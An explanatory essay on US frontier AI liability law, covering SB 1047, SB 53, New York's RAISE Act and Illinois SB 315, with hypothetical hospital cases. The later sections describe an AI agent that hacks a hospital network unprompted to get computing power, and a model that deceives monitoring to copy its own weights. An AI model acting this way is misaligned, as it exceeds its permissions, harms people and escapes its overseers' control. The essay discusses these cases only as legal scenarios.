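# Alternatives to Developer Liability for Managing Frontier AI Risk

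## What developer liability is and how the dispute began

Developer liability is the legal duty of a company that builds an AI model to pay for harm the model causes or enables. The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable ones, which most American laws and bills identify as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Some lawmakers and researchers fear that such models could help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, or could do serious damage without human direction. Making developers pay for such harm is one way to get them to guard against it. Many companies and legislators prefer other means, such as published safety plans, audits or government tests. The dispute has taken place mostly in the United States, and it took its present form in 2024 during the debate over a California bill called SB 1047.

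### The legal terms

Suppose a customer uses a developer's AI model to write malicious software, breaks into a hospital's network and locks the patient records. Surgeons cancel operations, and a patient dies. The customer has committed a crime but may be abroad, penniless or impossible to find, so the hospital and the patient's family seek compensation from the developer.

Under the ordinary American rule of negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), cites California's version, under which people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The family would have to show, for example, that the developer never checked whether the model could write working attack code, or that it found the model could and released it without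 safeguards. A developer that took reasonable care would owe the family nothing for the patient's death.

Under strict liability, the family would still have to show that the model caused the death, but the developer's precautions would be no defense. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting and crop dusting. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the legal scholar Weil (2024) argued that building frontier models belongs on the list. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a standard summary of American injury law, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. The second condition looks easy to meet because very few companies train frontier models. The first depends on how dangerous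 the models are, and Weil concedes that judges may hesitate to put any software in the same class as explosives.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. If a single item left the factory flawed, the maker is generally liable however careful it was. If the complaint is about the design or a missing warning, most courts apply a test closer to negligence and ask whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the injury. The family might argue that the safeguards were defectively designed because a cleverly worded request could defeat them. They would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product, not a service or a form of speech.

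Victims who win under any of these rules receive damages. Compensatory damages cover the loss, and punitive damages are added when the conduct was bad enough. Civil fines go to the state, whose attorney general brings the suit, and a statute sets the amount regardless of what the hospital lost. Criminal penalties can include prison and require a prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The attacker in the example plainly risks such penalties. An executive of the developer normally would not, unless they committed a separate crime such as lying to the state under oath about test results. Several laws that create no liability to victims still carry fines, so a developer could owe the state a million dollars without owing the patient's family anything.

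A testing duty and liability also take effect at different times. A duty to test a model before release applies whether or not anyone ever attacks a hospital, and a regulator can enforce it on release day. Liability arises only after an attack, so it protects the hospital beforehand only because the developer expects to pay afterwards. A company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of damages gives it little reason to reduce the risk of harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem, and Weil, who favors liability, treats it as a major difficulty for catastrophic AI risk.

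Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's, as when Congress overrides state law. A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. The developer in the example might escape the family's suit by showing that it had passed an approved audit. An open-weight model (or open model) is one whose trained parameters, called "weights", anyone can download, run and modify. If the attacker had used an open model, the developer could not have closed the account and probably would have learned of the attack only from news reports.

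### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or federal bill in the US to deal specifically with extreme risks from frontier models. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered versions of those models that were trained further ("fine-tuned") using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, put the main threshold at roughly ten times the computation used to train any existing model.

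The bill addressed "critical harms", which were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of damage from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person; and other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. An attack that locked one hospital's records for a week would probably not have qualified, and the hospital would have had to rely on ordinary negligence law, which the bill did not change.

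The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have set out the developer's tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. The developer would then have had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a yearly outside audit from 2026, and given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

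Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher, argued that the shutdown duty would kill open models, since nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) finds this objection more reasonable than most. Amendments in June had limited the duty for modified or copied versions to those "controlled by a developer", but they did not apply that limit to "a covered model", so the duty could still cover a released open model. The August amendments closed this gap.

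The attorney general could enforce the bill by seeking fines, damages, punitive damages and court orders. The fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that just crossed the threshold, 10 percent is about $10 million, a fiftieth of the smallest financial loss that counted as a critical harm. Weil objected that training cost is a poor measure of danger. The bill also voided contract terms that would shift this liability onto customers, and it required courts to disregard corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid paying.

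Phillips-Robins and Singer say SB 1047 would have created new statutory liability that could have added significant legal risk. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, replied in effect in *Guide to SB 1047* that a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would already lose badly in court. Both are partly right, because the duty to take reasonable care already existed, but the bill added a public plaintiff with clear authority to sue, a set of fines, and written evidence of a developer's care. In judging that care, a court could consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of rival companies. Weil thought the bill too weak because it did not impose strict liability.

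### The perjury clause and the August amendments

Opponents said that SB 1047 would send developers to jail. According to Brookings, the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that programmers could be jailed simply for failing to foresee misuse of their software. The bill's successive versions show where the claim came from.

The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) provided for three statements to a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division, each made "under penalty of perjury". Before training, a developer could certify that a model qualified for an exemption from most duties because the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. It could certify the same thing after training, with test results attached. For any large model without the exemption, the chief technology officer or someone more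 senior had to certify each year that the company was complying.

So the early bill did create criminal exposure, but for lying. Perjury in California requires that a person willfully state as true something the person knows to be false. An officer who certified that tests had found no dangerous capability, despite knowing of contrary results, could have faced charges. Neither an officer who made an honest mistake nor an engineer whose model was used in the hospital attack could have been charged. The April text also had a small safe harbor for good-faith mistakes about the exemption, provided that the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied. Brookings does report a more realistic concern, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause aggressively.

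Amendments that the Assembly privacy committee proposed in June removed the exemption, and the perjury language was removed in August. The final text still called for a yearly statement from the same senior officer, but as a plain "statement of compliance" to the attorney general. Existing law on false documents would have covered any lies in it. Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill as amended "imposes no new criminal liability". Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, but the final text supports the claim.

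The same round of amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the older, more familiar standard of reasonable care. It also limited fines to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings slightly overstates this last change when it says the state could not sue until critical harm was at least imminent, since the final text attached the condition to the fines and listed court orders separately. Still, the state lost most of its power to punish carelessness before anyone was hurt.

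Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked for roughly this in a July letter. The letter proposed that the bill focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they cause, instead of on enforcement before harm occurs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). At least one frontier developer therefore preferred liability after harm to supervision before it, which is hard to reconcile with accounts of SB 1047 as a dispute in which industry opposed liability.

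### The vote and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the legislative history at Plural Policy. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Musk called it "a tough call" in a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, firmly supported the bill.

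Opposition to the bill crossed party lines. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it, calling it "ill-informed" (KQED, *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*). Meta worried mainly about the effect on open models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts, and OpenAI (2024), in a letter opposing the bill, stressed its support for federal regulation.

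Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. His veto message (Newsom, 2024) has little to do with liability. It does not mention damages, fines or perjury, and it even calls for "severe consequences for bad actors". Newsom mainly objected to the bill's scope. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so put strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, but he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and accepted that California might have to act alone.

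Senator Scott Wiener's office responded in a statement that voluntary commitments from industry are not enforceable and that the veto left developers under no binding restrictions from American policymakers. After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts for a new framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that Li, who had opposed the bill, would lead the effort. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the group's recommendations resembled much of what Newsom had vetoed, but without any serious discussion of legal liability.

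People have proposed several alternatives to liability. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on published safety plans and incident reports. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that bills in New York and Michigan also emphasized transparency, and that the Michigan bill included yearly outside audits. OpenAI (2025) urged Newsom to align state rules with national standards, and Transformer reports that the company wanted California to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Separate proposals would have governments test models or have licensed private bodies assess developers' safety practices. Some proposals would use insurance to regulate developers, though Weil wanted compulsory insurance to supplement liability rather than replace it. Others would grant immunity from lawsuits to developers that meet set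 safety duties. Supporters of open models would have governments encourage their release and aim the law at harmful uses. This focus on use somewhat resembles Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 did not consider where and how people use a model.

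## The case against holding developers liable

Most critics of developer liability accept that someone should pay when AI causes harm. But they argue that the company that trained the model is usually the wrong party to hold liable, and that holding it liable would deprive the public of technology worth more than the harm prevented. They also see developer liability as a break with past policy. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), called it "divergent from 30 to 40 years of policy" on software, though he allowed that "maybe" AI justifies it (Fortune, 2024).

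People disagree about how much developer liability would change existing law. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer under ordinary injury law, and that SB 1047 added a much narrower form of liability. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) answered that existing liability is small in practice, because software usually comes with a contract and California courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss when a contract governs the matter. That is a fair description of the situation of a customer whose software fails, but the limit on claims for financial loss would not stop a claim over a patient's death.

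### Foreseeing and controlling a general-purpose tool

Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng compared AI to an electric motor in an essay for Time. The same motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. Ng concluded that lawmakers should regulate applications, such as the blender, rather than the motor. Li (2024) similarly argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* that no developer can "predict every possible use" of a model, so liability would force developers to "act defensively".

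Li's argument assumes that the law would require such predictions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that SB 1047 required only reasonable safeguards against a short list of severe harms. Similarly, negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen. Developers do foresee the worst cases, and a company that tests for a danger can hardly call it unforeseeable. Wiener (2024) noted in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as potential threats from their own models.

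The motor analogy is also weak because a motor maker loses control of the motor when it sells it, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a16z concedes that developers are better placed than users to change a model's design, but objects that reducing risk this way can make the product less useful. Its example is an application that refuses to produce illegal content but does so after repeated manipulation. To bring that risk close to zero, the provider might have to refuse whole subjects or make every answer generic, which would hurt honest users. This is a better argument than the claim that control is impossible. But negligence law already takes such drawbacks into account, since reasonable care does not include precautions whose burden far exceeds the harm they prevent. The argument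 is stronger against strict liability, under which the developer would also pay for the harm that reasonable precautions don't prevent.

### Suing the misuser instead

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay for a16z, Perault (2025) points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no separate regime for how companies make hammers. a16z also noted that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. The firm's later guide proposes that courts presume the user is liable for "prompted outputs" unless the plaintiff shows that responsibility clearly lies with the developer. Developers could then have many suits dismissed before the costly fact-finding stage.

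The White House included part of this idea in its March 2026 recommendations to Congress. According to Fox News, it recommended that states not be able to "penalize AI developers for a third party’s unlawful conduct". Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares this potential liability shield to the statutory defenses that protect gun manufacturers.

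These arguments assume that the law can reach the misuser and that the misuser can pay. The attacker in the hospital example might meet neither condition, and no individual could compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack. Courts can also hold a criminal and a careless company responsible for the same injury. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, adds that a model's design and its user's input produce the output together, which makes "third-party conduct" hard to define. Tran thinks a narrow state duty, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have crisis-prevention protocols, would probably survive the White House rule. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapting safeguards might not, because a developer could argue that the state was punishing it for what users did.

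### Standards of care and unpredictable damages

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that SB 1047 based liability on technical guidance that "does not yet exist". Meta's Rob Sherman similarly objected that there were no benchmarks for the bill's proposed safety tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. a16z said that courts might clarify the bill's vague terms over time, but that the uncertainty would discourage developers in the short term.

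The premise is that a court needs an agreed technical standard before it can judge whether a developer was careful. Wiener answered that a legislature that waits for complete standards will never legislate, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had already issued draft guidance on misuse. Courts can also compare a developer with its rivals, and Transformer notes that published safety policies could help them do so. The objection should therefore weaken as the industry's practices settle, although the first few defendants would still learn the standard only after being sued. a16z is inconsistent on this point, because its guide recommends asking whether a safer design existed whose benefits outweighed its costs. A judge or jury could answer that only by making the technical judgments that critics say courts are not ready to make.

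Suppose a developer is liable for a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 million, and a developer that considered only this figure would spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But nobody knows the real odds, so an insurer might charge far more than $2 million or refuse cover, and a startup's investors might drop a useful product rather than risk the whole company. a16z fears a "liability cartel", in which only the richest firms can survive a run of lawsuits. In its framework, the White House also warned of "open-ended liability" and "excessive litigation", though NBC News' *White House releases AI legislation framework* reports that this passage concerned child safety.

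The main reply is that the judgment-proof problem has the opposite effect. A startup worth $50 million has an expected loss of only $50,000 in this example, a fortieth of the expected harm. Fear of the unknown may make such a company too cautious, but its limited assets may make it too careless, and the argument alone does not show which effect is larger.

The remedies a16z suggests would also limit liability without abolishing it. They include caps on damages, a deadline for lawsuits that runs from the product's release, and "several" liability, under which each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. In the hospital case, if the jury assigned 90 percent of the fault to an attacker whom nobody can find, several liability would leave the family with a tenth of its loss recovered.

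### Personal exposure

a16z made a more careful complaint about SB 1047's perjury clause than the claim that it could send engineers to prison. A senior officer would have had to certify the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might cause, and the risk that the company's safeguards would fail. These are forecasts, and a16z feared that an officer who left out a remote danger might later face prosecution. Lawyers would therefore advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the statement less informative. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which, past a certain point, more disclosure went with worse decisions by analysts.

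The fear would be well founded only if a prosecutor could treat a bad forecast as a lie, and Wiener replied that wrong predictions are not perjury. The clause also applied to only one senior officer, so it is hard to see why it would have driven researchers away. Ng considered the clause's removal an improvement but still opposed the bill. The worry about padded disclosures remains, however, because it applies to any law that makes companies describe their risks.

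### Small firms, universities and open models

Critics often said that SB 1047 would burden startups and universities. a16z pointed out that several startups it had funded had each raised well over $100 million to train models, but the bill's threshold was based on the computing cost of a single model, not the money a company had raised. The firm's stronger objection was that the bill then covered some modified models regardless of cost, though later amendments set a minimum cost. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold but argued that they would cross it if public investment grew.

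The argument is stronger against liability in general. Ordinary injury law applies to companies of any size, and a startup with no in-house lawyer must pay to defend even a suit it wins. Lawmakers could exempt small firms or make weak claims easier to dismiss, but exemptions have a drawback. In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) warned that if a law covers only a few large companies, those companies may gain too much influence over how regulators apply it.

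Small firms also depend on models that larger companies give away, and Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing them if they were held liable for misuse. Startups argued in a letter, reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, that companies have little or no control over a model once someone has downloaded it. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation objected to "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* asked lawmakers to limit developers' duties to situations that developers control.

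Both sides of the debate over California's AI bill compared models to cars. GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations* quotes Anjney Midha of a16z, who likened the bill to blaming a carmaker for every accident in a car that the driver had modified. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, compared a harmful model to a car whose seat belts fail. The right comparison depends on what the user changed. Brookings found a flaw in the May version of the bill, which let someone alter another company's model indefinitely without taking on the liability.

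The best reply to the open-model argument is that the developer decides whether to release the model. The developer cannot recall copies, but it can check beforehand whether someone could cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and a court could judge the developer's care as of the release date. This reply does not remove the critics' fear, because if no known safeguard survives retraining, reasonable care might mean keeping a sufficiently dangerous model closed. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much danger the model adds.

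### When the model acts without being asked

The engine maker's defense fits the hospital attack fairly well, because a criminal chose the target and the purpose. Suppose instead that an accounting firm tells an AI agent to process a large batch of invoices by morning. The agent runs short of computing power and breaks into the hospital's network to use its servers, though nobody asked or wanted it to. The records system crashes and a patient dies.

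The accounting firm gave a lawful instruction, so there is no misuser to sue, and the White House's language on a third party's unlawful conduct does not seem to apply. It is less clear how the a16z presumption applies. The firm did prompt the agent, which might make the break-in a "prompted output", and the guide illustrates its exception with a developer that "intentionally designs a product to commit wrongdoing", which this developer did not do. Unless a statute said otherwise, the accounting firm could end up liable for a decision it did not make and could not have inspected.

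The engine analogy now favors the family, because the maker is the natural suspect when a motor starts by itself and injures someone. The developer might still show that the accounting firm had given the agent reckless permissions, or that someone had retrained an open model before the firm used it. It could also argue that it did not foresee this particular break-in, but the general danger was foreseeable enough for SB 1047 to list harmful acts by models with little human oversight.

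The lack of technical standards is, if anything, a bigger problem in this case, because a court would have to decide how much testing for unprompted behavior is enough. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes strict liability, which would avoid that question but worsen the problem of unpredictable damages. The arguments about damages, personal exposure and small firms still apply, since they concern the cost of being sued and not who caused the harm. They support capping or narrowing liability, but not moving it to the user.

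Some actual disputes fall between these two cases. Tran discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. The teenager helped shape every exchange, yet the plaintiffs argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. Tran expects courts to find it increasingly hard to separate design failures from unexpected use.

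### What the critics want instead

Few critics oppose all new laws. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from NetChoice and other trade groups, came close to doing so when it called the bill's critical harms "theoretical". Perault opposed new rules on how companies build models and favored better enforcement of existing law, with technical training for prosecutors.

Other opponents of the bill wanted different rules. OpenAI argued that federal agencies have the expertise on weapons and national security, and said almost nothing about liability. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Nancy Pelosi said she wanted California to lead in protecting consumers but thought the bill "more harmful than helpful" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California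 AI safety bill*, 2024). Lofgren and Eshoo proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, and praised the bill's public reporting and whistleblower protections. Ng supported laws against particular uses, such as sexual deepfakes. Frazier (2025), a legal scholar who testified to a House subcommittee, accepted that AI had made biological weapons easier to create and concluded that Congress alone should regulate frontier development.

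In July 2024 Wiener complained that neither a16z nor Y Combinator had offered a realistic alternative. a16z has since published a federal agenda that includes a national transparency standard for AI models and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks. The industry objected to more than liability. When Wiener left liability out of his next bill, SB 53, Transformer found that companies complained instead about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. Some critics of SB 1047 viewed SB 53 more favorably. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* calls SB 1047 "heavy-handed" but welcomes SB 53 because its disclosures could give lawmakers the information they need to write better rules later.

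## Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the group published in June 2025, described its approach as "trust but verify". Developers would still design their own safety practices, but they would have to publish them, and outsiders would check their claims.

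The argument is that developers know far more than legislators about what their models can do and how well the safeguards work. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas. A legislature that writes detailed rules without this information may get them wrong, and early choices are hard to undo. The working group therefore favored laws that produce evidence through public reporting, outside testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. It did not want lawmakers to wait for a disaster, and it also counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence.

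None of the report's eight principles addresses who should pay when a model causes harm. The only safe harbor they mention would protect outside evaluators who test models, not developers. A legislator who followed the report's advice closely would end up with a disclosure law. But the report takes no position on any particular bill, so its silence on who should pay is hardly an argument against liability.

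That law is SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as an effort to carry out the report's recommendations and as much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun a training run meant to exceed that number. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The developer must have used that much computing itself, so a startup that lightly retrains another company's model seems to fall outside the law. This removes one of a16z's complaints about SB 1047. A "large frontier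 developer", which carries most of the duties, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

Those duties mostly concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. If a criminal directed a model step by step in an attack on a power grid, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, however many people died, because a human was overseeing the model.

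Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not set danger thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

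Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller company's report is short and gives facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

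The same office receives reports of "critical safety incidents", which every frontier developer must file within 15 days of discovering one. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, accesses or alters a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

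Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The hospital examples show how narrow the list of reportable incidents is. If a customer uses a model to lock the hospital's records and a patient dies, the developer doesn't have to report it, because nobody stole the weights and the model did what its user asked. The developer probably does have to report a death caused by an accounting firm's agent breaking into the hospital without being told to, because that seems to be a "loss of control", though SB 53 doesn't define the term.

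SB 53 also protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

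Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. They apply when a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue breaks the law if it hides an incident, but faces no fine. SB 53 gives victims no damages, and a developer owes no fine for the catastrophe itself. SB 1047 would have allowed damages and much larger fines.

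### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendment replaced the original text with one modeled closely on SB 53 and dropped the limit on releases.

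California and New York require developers' frameworks to cover the same ten topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the requirements identical, but New York makes developers describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ more. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this a "marked departure" from California.

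New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the system. Large developers pay for the office and must register their owners and contacts with it. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider new reporting requirements, such as what a company must disclose after an incident. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services the much smaller power to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own.

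Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It uses the same "core regulatory template" as the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main addition, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), is that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the audits and safety frameworks until 2028, but the rest of the law takes effect in 2027.

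| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same, with an exemption for university research | Same as California |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
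| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Private right to sue under the law | Only for employees who suffer retaliation | None | None |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

### Ordinary lawsuits

All three laws leave existing injury law alone. SB 53 provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the New York and Illinois laws contain the same words. The family of the patient who died in the hospital attack could still sue the developer for negligence. It could not sue just because the developer breached a reporting duty, because New York and Illinois expressly rule that out and California lets only its attorney general seek fines. New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm,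 which matters only if people can still sue. SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill, instead proposed immunity for developers that met similar duties.

Disclosure may even make negligence suits easier to win. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two senior staff must approve any access to the weights, and the family's lawyer finds out that a single contractor could copy them. The developer would have trouble explaining the broken promise, though it would not settle the case. Incident reports will be harder for the family to get, because all three states exempt them from public-records requests, but a court could still order a developer to hand over its own copy. California's legislature seems to have expected negligence law to keep working, since it wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

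### A theft of model weights under the three laws

Suppose that in March 2028, when all three laws are fully in force, a large developer discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its newest model. The intruders can run the model on their own machines and train away its safeguards, but nobody has been hurt yet.

The developer does not have to report the theft to any of the three states. Each law counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Read literally, the 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, and this theft is not yet a critical safety incident. If the model itself, rather than human burglars, had arranged the copying by deceiving the company's monitoring systems, the developer would probably have to report it even though nobody was hurt.

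The states might learn of the theft in other ways. An employee on the security team who reasonably believed that the company's lax practices had created a danger of mass casualties could tell the attorney general of California or Illinois, with legal protection against retaliation. New York's law has no whistleblower section. The Illinois auditor might find that the company had ignored its own security practices, though perhaps many months later. The company could also redact sensitive details from the copy of the audit report it sends the state. The company can stay silent about the theft, but it cannot issue a misleading statement that its weights are secure.

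In May the thieves use their copy to attack a hospital, and a patient dies as a result. No reporting deadline starts until the developer learns of the connection, and it cannot see what happens on the thieves' machines. If investigators trace the attack to the stolen model and tell the developer on May 10, it must report to New York's office and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general by May 13. It has until May 25 to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If more deaths are imminent, it must alert the police or another suitable authority by May 11.

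The officials who receive these reports can pass them on to other government agencies, including federal ones. But the three laws do not let them order the company to tighten its security or withdraw the model, and other hospitals have no right to see the reports. The public will learn of the incident only from anonymous totals in the annual reports due around January 2029. The attorneys general can sue if the company reported late, lied, or broke the security promises in its framework, but a first violation in each state would cost it at most $3 million in total. If the company kept its promises and met the deadlines, it would owe nothing under these laws, and the family would have to rely on an ordinary negligence suit.

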